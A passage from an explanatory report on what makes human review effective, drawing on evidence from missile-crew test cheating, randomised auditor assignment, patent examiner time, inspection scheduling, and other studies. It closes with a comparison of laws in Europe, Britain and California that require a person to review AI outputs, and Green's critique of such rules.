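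Launch crews also took shortcuts. One officer may sleep during a shift underground if the blast door protecting the control centre is shut. The Associated Press reported in October 2013 that the Air Force had caught crews twice that year with the door open while an officer slept, and missile officers told the agency that it happened more often. In a separate case at Minot, crew members reported that they had fallen asleep while they were supposed to be watching a container of missile codes (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Commanders need admissions like this to learn about lapses early, but officers are less likely to make them when they expect any mistake to end their careers.

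### Too little inspection, then too much

Retired general Larry Welch, who led the Defense Science Board's inquiry into the Minot flight, told senators in 2008 that the scope of nuclear inspections was "too thin" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*). The Air Force then inspected much more. Three and a half years after the flight, the board recommended fewer inspections, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*. Welch also co-led the independent review of 2014, whose members thought that preparing for inspections had displaced the mission.

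One of the reviewers' examples is the personnel reliability programme, which is supposed to ensure that people are fit to work with nuclear weapons. Commanders had added burdensome record-keeping to avoid criticism from inspectors. The Pentagon then removed most of the extra demands from its directive, but the reviewers found no commander who had told staff to stop the extra record-keeping. Most commanders acknowledged that the records protected them against inspection findings but did little to show whether their people were fit for duty.

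Inspectors could also fail a whole missile wing over one person's mistake. The separate *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2014) notes that a submarine inspection involves 180 sailors and a missile wing inspection about 4,000 airmen. Someone is more likely to make a mistake in a larger group, so failing everyone for one error is much harsher on a wing than on a submarine. It also gives all 4,000 airmen a reason to hide their errors from commanders.

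Welch's two complaints are compatible. In 2008, inspectors were watching too little of the real work, and in 2014 they were demanding flawless records of things that mattered much less. But the 2014 reviewers relied mainly on interviews and their own judgement, and people who undergo inspections have a reason to say there are too many. Inspections did find some real problems. Malmstrom failed a safety and security inspection in 2013, for example, but no inspection uncovered the cheating that came out the next year.

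### Pass or fail

In March 2014, the general in charge of the three missile wings removed nine officers from leadership posts at Malmstrom, nearly the whole operational chain of command, and accepted the wing commander's resignation. The nine moved to staff jobs. The officers who had cheated faced anything from a letter of counselling to a court martial.

The Air Force also stopped recording scores, so officers now only passed or failed, with the pass mark still at 90%. Wilson planned to adopt more of the Air Force's system for flight crews, who receive a file of the important questions in advance and take tests on them every quarter. Evaluators would also watch missile crews at work, on a 17-month cycle. Issuing the questions in advance should make a leaked test less valuable, because officers are meant to study its contents anyway.

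Pass/fail scoring removes the motive to cheat for an officer who would have scored 28 and wanted 30, but not for one who would have failed with 25. About one in twenty failed the retest. Cheating should become less common, but those who still cheat will more often be the people the test is supposed to catch. The Air Force would still need to supervise the tests and watch crews at work.

The wider remedy was the Force Improvement Program, in which 69 people from the missile bases and other nuclear units surveyed staff and families and interviewed 835 people. They asked staff which rules and shortages were getting in their way, something commanders had seldom learned from inspections. Wilson used their findings and those of Holmes's inquiry to draw up nearly 400 proposals.

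There is little evidence about the effects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed up on the 2014 reviews for years. In 2017 and 2021, it concluded that the Pentagon could improve how it monitored progress on the reviews' recommendations. The office checked whether the Pentagon was carrying out the recommendations and tracking the results, but it did not measure whether launch officers had stopped sharing answers.

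### Was it only Malmstrom?

Holmes's inquiry established a good deal about Malmstrom from the messages, which showed who had sent what to whom. Investigators therefore did not have to rely on anyone's memory or candour, which helped because the four officers at the centre had lawyers from the start and the team could not interview them.

Wilson also said that there was no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases, but this conclusion is much weaker. Holmes's team spoke to commanders and focus groups there, and Wilson asked every crew member whether they knew of compromised tests. Nobody reported any, but an officer who did would have risked his own career. At Malmstrom, investigators had implicated about half of the launch officers and nobody had come forward, so the same question might well have got the same answer there a year earlier. When a reporter asked whether anyone had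 done forensic analysis at the other two bases, Wilson answered that investigators had gone where the evidence took them. Instructors at Vandenberg trained officers for all three wings, so it would be surprising if only those sent to Malmstrom had learned to expect help.

An inquiry's terms also affect how widely it spreads the blame. After the Minot flight, Raaberg had to investigate one unauthorised transfer, and the Air Force attributed it to a breakdown among a small group at two bases. A second team reviewed the whole Air Force and Welch's team reviewed the Department of Defense, and both found problems that began with senior leaders. Senator John Warner pointed out in 2008 that an isolated incident was hard to reconcile with a long decline in discipline. In the Navy's Charleston case, investigators examined the accused sailors but did not try to determine whether the wider organisation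 was at fault. At Malmstrom, investigators criticised leaders far up the chain, but nobody outside the wing was punished (Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*).

Reviewers from outside the chain of command are freer to criticise it, but they still depend on what its members tell them. The Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* finished gathering information in December 2012, by which time officers at Malmstrom had been sharing test answers for a year. In May 2014, while the Pentagon's reviews were under way, a maintenance team at F.E. Warren caused $1.8 million of damage to a Minuteman III (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Mishap Withheld*). The Air Force made the accident public in January 2016, and the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had not told the reviewers about it.

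## Experiments that changed the conditions of review

When the Air Force tried to fix problems in its missile wings, where officers had been sharing test answers, it changed the scoring, the tests and the commanders at about the same time. Even if the sharing had stopped, nobody could have known which change was responsible. To isolate the effect of a change, researchers have to compare reviewers who work under different conditions but are otherwise alike. Sometimes they can assign the conditions at random. More often they study a change that an employer made for its own reasons, such as giving promoted staff less time for each item.

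### An auditor the client cannot choose

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the air and water. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but proper sampling and laboratory tests would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator didn't trust the reports and gave them only a token review.

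In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change how auditors were assigned and paid at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, they assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

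The colleges also measured a sample of plants outside the scheme. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose ones that would not attract attention.

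Outside the scheme, about 29% of the auditors' readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant as within the limit. The scheme cut these false reports by about 80%. Some continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings under it still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year. They reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new scheme. Because the same firms were more truthful about some clients than others, the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with honest ones. This also suggests that false sign-offs are not purely a matter of character.

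Duflo and colleagues also measured whether the audits reduced pollution, whereas most researchers who study review don't measure its intended outcome. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that plants in the scheme polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The evidence that the scheme reduced pollution is convincing, but the size of the reduction is less certain because the average is sensitive to a few control plants with extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

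The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them caused the effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business even with repeat measurements. If auditors were assigned at random but badly paid, they could not afford to take the samples. If they were well paid but no one repeated their measurements, a factory could bribe them. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because taking real samples cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more per audit on average, while the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher.

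Reported pollution in the scheme jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, although the average fee stayed the same. This is some evidence that the bonus had its own effect, and it supports the effort models, in which a larger stake makes a reviewer look harder. But the researchers also showed auditors how their first-year readings scored under the bonus formula, so some of the jump may be a response to learning that their errors were visible. The jump also suggests that auditors had been slipping. Reported pollution had fallen through the first year, which cleaner plants could explain, but cleaner plants don't explain why the readings rose again when the bonus began.

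Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. Software chooses the auditor, so neither officials nor factories have any say, and factories pay a fixed cost. The new guidelines also required checks of auditors' accuracy, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. J-PAL does not report any later measurement of whether the audits stayed accurate once the system was routine.

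In August 2025, India's environment ministry issued national audit rules that also assign auditors at random (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators as well. The reasoning behind the Gujarat trial supports this view, since the trial gives no reason to expect random assignment alone to produce the full effect.

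### Fewer hours for the same decision

A US patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so she must grant it unless she can find and explain a reason to refuse. She is therefore more likely to approve an application if she runs out of time. If a review step's default is refusal, the same time pressure might block sound work instead.

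The Patent Office sets the hours an examiner gets for each application based on the field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10% to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence applications gets 45.1 hours for each one at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. For compound tools, one of the least complex fields, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed about 9,000 examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. The study was observational but has some of the advantages of an experiment. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a team, so a promoted examiner does not receive better inventions. Comparing each examiner with her earlier self also removes lasting differences in leniency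 between examiners.

An examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, or 10.3 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. The office granted 68% of applications overall, so either figure is a large change for the same person doing the same job.

The other evidence suggests that the higher grant rate reflects less scrutiny rather than senior examiners being better at recognising good inventions. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners with less time searched less for prior art and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources. Patents granted after such promotions were also less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application. This comparison resembles giving the same file to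 a qualified outsider, but it covers only inventions whose owners applied in all three places.

The result also helps separate lack of time from lack of motive as explanations. The basic structure of overtime, bonuses and work credits did not change with these promotions, so the examiners' incentives stayed much the same while the time they had for each review fell. Hollnagel's account, in which people skip checks because they never have time to be thorough, fits this better than a model in which reviewers lose interest. For a reviewer in this position, a smaller quota would probably help more than a bonus for catching errors.

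The benefit of restoring examiners' time is harder to estimate. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman projected that doubling examination time would lower the patent office's grant rate by 19 percentage points. This assumes that senior examiners would use the extra hours as they did when they were junior, but some might have learned shortcuts that they would keep.

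### The last inspection of the day

Reviewers who have the same time for each item may still differ in how carefully they look. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) proposed that the results of food-safety inspections depend partly on the inspector's schedule. Their data include 5,328 visits that were the inspector's first of the day and 3,618 that were the second (Ibanez and Toffel, *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*).

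The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each successive visit in a day, which adds up to about 9% fewer by the fourth visit. They also cited 5.1% fewer on visits that risked keeping them past the end of their shift. The decline over the day is small compared with the change in patent decisions, but it affects every working day and is easy to reduce.

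In the published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with worse compliance or a worsening record. This effect is harder to interpret than the effect of fatigue. A dirty kitchen might make an inspector more alert at the next one, so that she catches violations she would otherwise miss, or it might make her harsher than the next kitchen deserves. Without a second inspection of the same kitchens, we can't tell whether the higher counts were more accurate.

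The best-known figures from this research are extrapolations, because nobody changed inspectors' schedules and measured the effect on illness. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports that better schedules could help Americans avoid 19 million foodborne illnesses and nearly 51,000 hospitalisations. That estimate holds only if the uncited violations are real, owners correct them once an inspector notices, and the corrections prevent illness at the rate the researchers assumed.

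If inspectors tire by the same amount each day, reordering their visits mostly changes which kitchens they inspect while tired. They would find more violations only if they visited the riskiest kitchens first. Shorter runs of inspections, or breaks between visits, could help every kitchen.

### Tracking people, then stopping

Cleaning one's hands before touching a patient resembles a review step in that staff must do it many times a shift, it rarely makes a visible difference, and skipping it normally leaves no trace. On average, hospital staff do it less than half the time they should. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) studied what happened when hospitals began to track individual caregivers. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to Washington University in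 St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

Hand-washing compliance rose at first after tracking began, then gradually declined. After three years, it was back to its level in the first month of tracking, according to KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018). That was still better than before tracking, and the researchers calculated that the whole gain would take ten years to disappear.

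Some units stopped tracking individuals but kept recording how often people used the dispensers. Staats and colleagues report that compliance in these units fell below its pre-tracking level. An organisation that runs a monitoring campaign for a year and then ends it may therefore finish worse off than if it had never begun.

One explanation is that caregivers who used to clean their hands for the patient's sake had come to do it because they were being monitored. Staff may also have taken the end of tracking as a sign that managers no longer cared. But the units that stopped tracking were not chosen at random. They may have had weaker leadership or other problems, and their compliance might have fallen anyway. The rise and gradual decline are better established than the reason for the drop after tracking ended. The researchers, quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, concluded that individual tracking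 is "not a panacea" and that it depends on norms, culture and leadership.

The measure also covered only recorded compliance. A dispenser can register that someone took gel but not whether she rubbed it in properly, and a rise in use does not prove that fewer patients caught infections. Software that records whether a reviewer opened a document would have the same limitation.

### Feedback while there is still time to repeat the check

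For years, observers in the operating rooms at Long Island Jewish Medical Center in New York recorded almost perfect use of the surgical checklist, yet the kinds of mistakes it should prevent still happened. In 2013, the hospital put cameras in 23 rooms and hired a company to watch the video remotely. The auditors checked whether, at each of the checklist's three pauses, the team read from the script, paid attention, took a minimum amount of time and did the check at the right stage. In the first two months, only 16% of the pauses before the incision passed.

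The hospital then retrained the staff, and the researchers randomly assigned rooms to receive feedback or not. The auditors sampled the video every two minutes. In rooms with feedback, results appeared within about three minutes on screens in the corridors and lounges, and staff received text alerts such as "time out failed". A support team also contacted staff in rooms that had failed so they could repeat the check.

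Over the next three months, 84.4% of the pauses before the incision passed in rooms with feedback and 62.7% in rooms without it. The researchers report that feedback multiplied the odds of a pass by 3.37, though the pass rate itself was only about a third higher. The trial's summary gives 77% for the rooms without feedback, but 62.7% is more consistent with the reported odds ratio.

Rooms without feedback also improved, from 16% to 63%. Retraining, the cameras themselves and staff who moved between the two groups of rooms could all have contributed. In the random comparison, feedback therefore accounts for about a third of the total rise in the rooms that had it. If staff carried good habits from the rooms with feedback to the rooms without it, the true effect of feedback was larger.

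When every room received feedback for another two months, 95% of these pauses passed. The trial ended soon afterwards, so it could not show whether the results would decline over three years, as they did with hand hygiene. The service cost $40 per room per day, plus equipment and training. The company that supplied it funded the study.

The video had no sound, so a team could pass by standing still for a minute while someone held the script, even if nobody noticed that the surgeon had named the wrong side. No wrong-site operation or forgotten instrument occurred during the trial, but these are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that the feedback made surgery safer. The trial is good evidence that quick feedback changes visible behaviour. Testing whether teams catch more errors would require something like the deliberate mistakes that surgeons made in Germany.

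### Rare errors and planted ones

Reviewers who seldom find an error may also become worse at seeing one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of objects, a rough imitation of an X-rayed bag. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The pictures were equally hard in each case, and only the share containing a tool differed.

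Other psychologists soon questioned the result. They found that people searching for rare targets often answered "nothing there" too quickly and realised their mistake a moment later. When people could correct their previous answer, they caught most of these slips. Wolfe's group then used more realistic baggage images and found that letting people correct an answer did not remove the effect. An undo button may therefore help reviewers fix hasty clicks, but not errors they never notice.

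The effect also appears among professionals. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms with known results to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in these images, compared with about 12% when radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer.

If rarity causes the misses, an organisation might reduce them by planting errors for reviewers to find. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns straight afterwards that the threat was planted, whether or not she flagged it. This gives her practice and lets her employer estimate her detection rate.

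Suppose a reviewer receives 10,000 items, 100 of which contain real errors, and misses 30 of those errors. Adding 1,000 items with planted errors raises the share of items with errors from 1% to 10%. If her miss rate then falls to 16%, as in Wolfe's laboratory, she will miss 16 real errors instead of 30, but she will have to review 10% more items.

The true burden would be higher, because people who expect to find something search longer and raise alarms on less evidence. Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* notes that searches for common objects produce many more false positives. Some of the improvement in detection therefore comes from people suspecting more items, including sound ones. The extra false alarms may be worthwhile when searching for bombs and tumours, but less so when each one delays someone's benefit payment.

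Seeding might also help only with the kinds of error that people plant. In a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items, they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection depended closely on how often each particular item appeared. The players weren't professional screeners, and some rare items may also have been harder to recognise. But if the same is true at work, planting familiar guns will do little to help a screener recognise an unusual explosive.

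Organisations can also use planted errors in short bursts of training. In 2007, Wolfe's group found that brief sessions with frequent targets and full feedback improved people's later searches for rare ones, even without feedback during those searches. Training reviewers this way would let an organisation keep planted errors out of its live work. However, reviewers would know they were being tested, so their results would be a poorer estimate of their ordinary detection rate.

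Airports see so few real bombs that they can hardly confirm that any of this catches more of them. The laboratory results make seeding promising, and seeding is useful for measuring performance even if it doesn't improve it. But the evidence from real work that seeding improves review is much weaker than the evidence for randomly assigning auditors or allowing more time per item.

### Making review lighter

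Removing a review step should do little harm if the step was catching little. Patent examiners offer a partial test, because two of their later promotions also remove supervision. The first lets an examiner sign preliminary decisions alone, and the second lets her sign everything alone. Adjusted for experience, her grant rate rose by 1.8 and 1.9 percentage points at these two promotions, compared with an average of about 1.7 points at each of the four earlier promotions, which left supervision unchanged.

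Grants did not jump suddenly when the second signature disappeared. However, the hours fell by only 7% or 8% at these two steps, compared with 10% to 13% at the earlier ones, so losing the second reviewer may still have had some effect. At most, the figures suggest that the supervisor's signature held back far fewer grants than the examiner's hours did.

The most rigorous recent test comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to one in which an AI system scored the risk in each image. One radiologist then read the images with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

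Results published in 2025 showed that the radiologists made 44% fewer readings and still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Some of the extra cancers could be small ones that would never have caused harm, so the more important result is from January 2026, when cancers found between screenings, which include those that radiologists had missed, were shown to be no more common with fewer readings (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76).

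The trial shows that an organisation can cut review hours without missing more, at least when it keeps the heavier review for the items most likely to need it. The Patent Office, by contrast, gives an examiner less time per application when she is promoted, however difficult the application is. The trial doesn't show that a second reading was useless, because the radiologists gained the system's marks when they lost a colleague on most images.

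The effect of dropping a check also depends on how people were doing it. A hospital would probably catch fewer errors without truly independent double-checks, but dropping primed checks like those in Sydney would probably do little harm and save many hours of nursing time. The hand hygiene case suggests that practice may not return to where it was before the check existed.

### The conditions compared

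| Condition | Effect | What researchers measured | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors, central pay and repeat measurements, with a later bonus | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance; pollution down 0.21 standard deviations | Accuracy of reports and real pollution | Strong for the package, weak for each part |
| Bonus for accuracy | Reported pollution up about 0.26 standard deviations when it began | Reports only | Suggestive, with no random comparison |
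| About half the hours per patent application | Grant rate up 10 to 19 points | Real decisions, with foreign patent offices as a partial check on quality | Fairly strong, though not randomised |
| Later position in the inspector's day | 3.2% fewer violations cited with each visit | Citations | Moderate for citations, weak for illness |
| Electronic tracking of individuals | Early rise, then gradual decline; below the starting level after removal | Recorded hand hygiene | Moderate for the rise and decline, weaker for the effect of removal |
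| Feedback within minutes | 84% of pauses before the incision passed, against 63% without feedback | Visible behaviour, without sound | Strong for behaviour over a few months, none for errors caught |
| More frequent targets | Misses down from 30% to 7% in the laboratory | Detection of known targets | Strong for the effect of rarity, limited for seeding in live work |
| One reader instead of two for lower-risk mammograms, with AI marks | 44% fewer readings, with no rise in cancers between screenings | Cancers found and missed | Strong for the combination, weak for removing a reader alone |

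## Rules that require a person to review AI outputs

Lawmakers who require a person to review AI outputs can also set the conditions of the review, as the regulator did in the Gujarat trial. The main rules mostly cover whether a reviewer is present, is competent and has the authority to change the outcome. None of them sets a minimum time for a review or requires anyone to measure what share of errors the reviewer catches.

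### Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of credit can. An organisation may take such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

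Article 22 therefore restricts decisions that nobody reviews, rather than requiring review, so an organisation can escape the restriction by adding a reviewer. European regulators have tried to rule out reviewers who only click "approve". Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* summarises their test. The oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, which fails the test and legally counts as no review.

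The Spanish authority also expects an organisation's data-protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of a planned use of personal data, to record the degree and stage of human involvement. But the assessment shows only how the organisation intended the review to work.

A court can examine what the reviewers did. In 2021, drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud argued in an Amsterdam court that software had fired them. Uber replied that two employees on its risk team had to agree before it closed an account, and the court accepted this. In 2023 the appeal court found the human involvement little more than symbolic despite the two approvals, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had.

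The EU's Court of Justice closed another way around Article 22 of the GDPR in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a bank employee's signature at the end does not necessarily count as review. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* calls this a broad interpretation of the article. However, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data-protection authority, notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

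Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments that would have made it easier to justify automated decisions by pointing to a contract. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the changes to Article 22 from an early draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

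### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess asylum claims. The provider, usually the company that builds the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 is also one of the few laws to name a psychological hazard, as it requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest demand, since a caseworker can know about automation bias and still have too little time to review each file carefully.

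Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. That support could include time, but the Act doesn't specify any. Providers would prove compliance mainly through technical documentation and instructions for use, and organisations using the system partly through the logs it generates.

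The strictest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities can be exempt where the law considers the requirement disproportionate, although a false match in those settings can lead to an arrest. Under the Act's explanatory Recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people can belong to the same organisation, one of them can be the system's operator, and automatic logging of the two verifications could be enough.

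A log of two names would show compliance but not fidelity. The Act doesn't specify whether "separately" means that the second person must not know the first one's answer. The nurses in Sydney hardly ever checked independently, even though their policy spelled out how. Both verifiers also start from the machine's proposed match, so each has already been given an answer. An organisation could test whether they are really comparing faces by including some pairs that it knows show different people.

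None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

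### Britain

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts the regulators' word "meaningful" into law. Ministers can define meaningful involvement further by regulation. The Act allows most solely automated decisions, as long as people can find out about them, object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly restricted.

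The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, went further than most in guidance it wrote under the old rule. It said that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Organisations therefore have a reason to track how often their reviewers disagree with the system and why. But a careful reviewer would also agree often with a very accurate system, and a reviewer who rejected one case in twenty at random would look independent. The guidance therefore needs its second condition, proof of genuine assessment, which is harder to supply.

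### California

Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law regulates competence more tightly than the European rules do. It also sets deadlines for insurers' decisions, which protect patients from delay but put more pressure on the reviewer. A regulator can inspect the insurer's files, but a physician's name on a denial doesn't show whether the physician opened the patient's record.

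A separate 2026 law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on AI in employment decisions in 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He signed a narrower version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to "rely solely" on an automated system when they discipline or fire an employee. If they rely on it "primarily", they must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and they cannot use the output if that person does not corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

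National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer who opens the personnel file finds that the employee is on protected leave, so the employer cannot act on the flag. But the law lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. If she looked only at the timecards, she would see the same absences and confirm the mistake, a common-mode error that the rule permits.

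SB 947 sets no qualifications or minimum time for the reviewer. Its main strength is the burden of proof it places on employers. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The employee also receives a notice stating that a human corroborated the output, though a company could put that statement in a template.

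The civil penalty under SB 947 is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes four hours of a manager's time at $75 an hour, skipping it saves $300, so the penalty alone deters only if the chance of paying it is above 60%. Courts can also award punitive damages. But the version comparison in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed a provision letting workers sue for damages themselves, so the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will have to bring the cases.

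### What each rule leaves out

| Rule | Presence | Competence | Time | Authority | Results | Likely proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Yes, to avoid the restriction | Yes | No | Yes | No | Impact assessment; evidence in court |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | No figure | Yes | No | Documentation, instructions, logs |
| AI Act, biometric matches | Two people | Yes | No | Yes | No | Log of two verifications |
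| British law and guidance | Yes, to avoid extra duties | Yes | No | Yes | Agreement rate as a warning sign | Records of reviews and reasons |
| California, insurance | Clinician decides | Yes, by licence and field | Deadline only | Yes | No | Inspection of files |
| California, SB 947 | Yes, if the system is the primary basis | No | No | A negative finding blocks the output | No | Employer's evidence; notice to employee |

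Lawmakers have reasons not to set a minimum review time. A suitable minimum for a simple claim would be far too short for a complex one, and a reviewer could let the time pass without reading. Regulating the results of review is easier than it looks, because a regulator could require an organisation to have someone who hasn't seen the AI output redo a sample of the reviewed decisions, much as the Gujarat trial checked its auditors.

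### Green's case against these rules

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks the underlying problem is the assumption that people can do what the rules require. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed American tools, one used in criminal justice and the other in child welfare.

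Green found three approaches to human review. The least strict policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and a token reviewer can satisfy them. Others stress that officials have discretion to depart from the algorithm, but this helps only if they do so in the right cases. The strictest demand "meaningful" human input, which assumes that people can understand the system and avoid relying on it too much. Green argues that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of these functions.

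His second objection follows from the first. If a rule permits a controversial algorithm as long as a person oversees it, and the oversight doesn't work, the rule gives official approval to a faulty tool. Agencies and vendors gain a false sense of security and can shift blame for errors to frontline staff.

How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without the rule. Suppose officials working alone get 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong, and an algorithm gets 1,200 wrong. If reviewers catch a quarter of the algorithm's errors and change none of its correct answers, 900 errors remain, fewer than officials would make alone. If they catch 5%, 1,140 remain, which is better than the algorithm without review but worse than officials alone. Reviewers have to catch one in six of the algorithm's errors to match officials working alone. Below that rate, Green's criticism holds if the agency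 adopted the tool because review was promised. If the agency would have used the tool anyway, even reviewers who catch only 5% of its errors prevent 60 of them.

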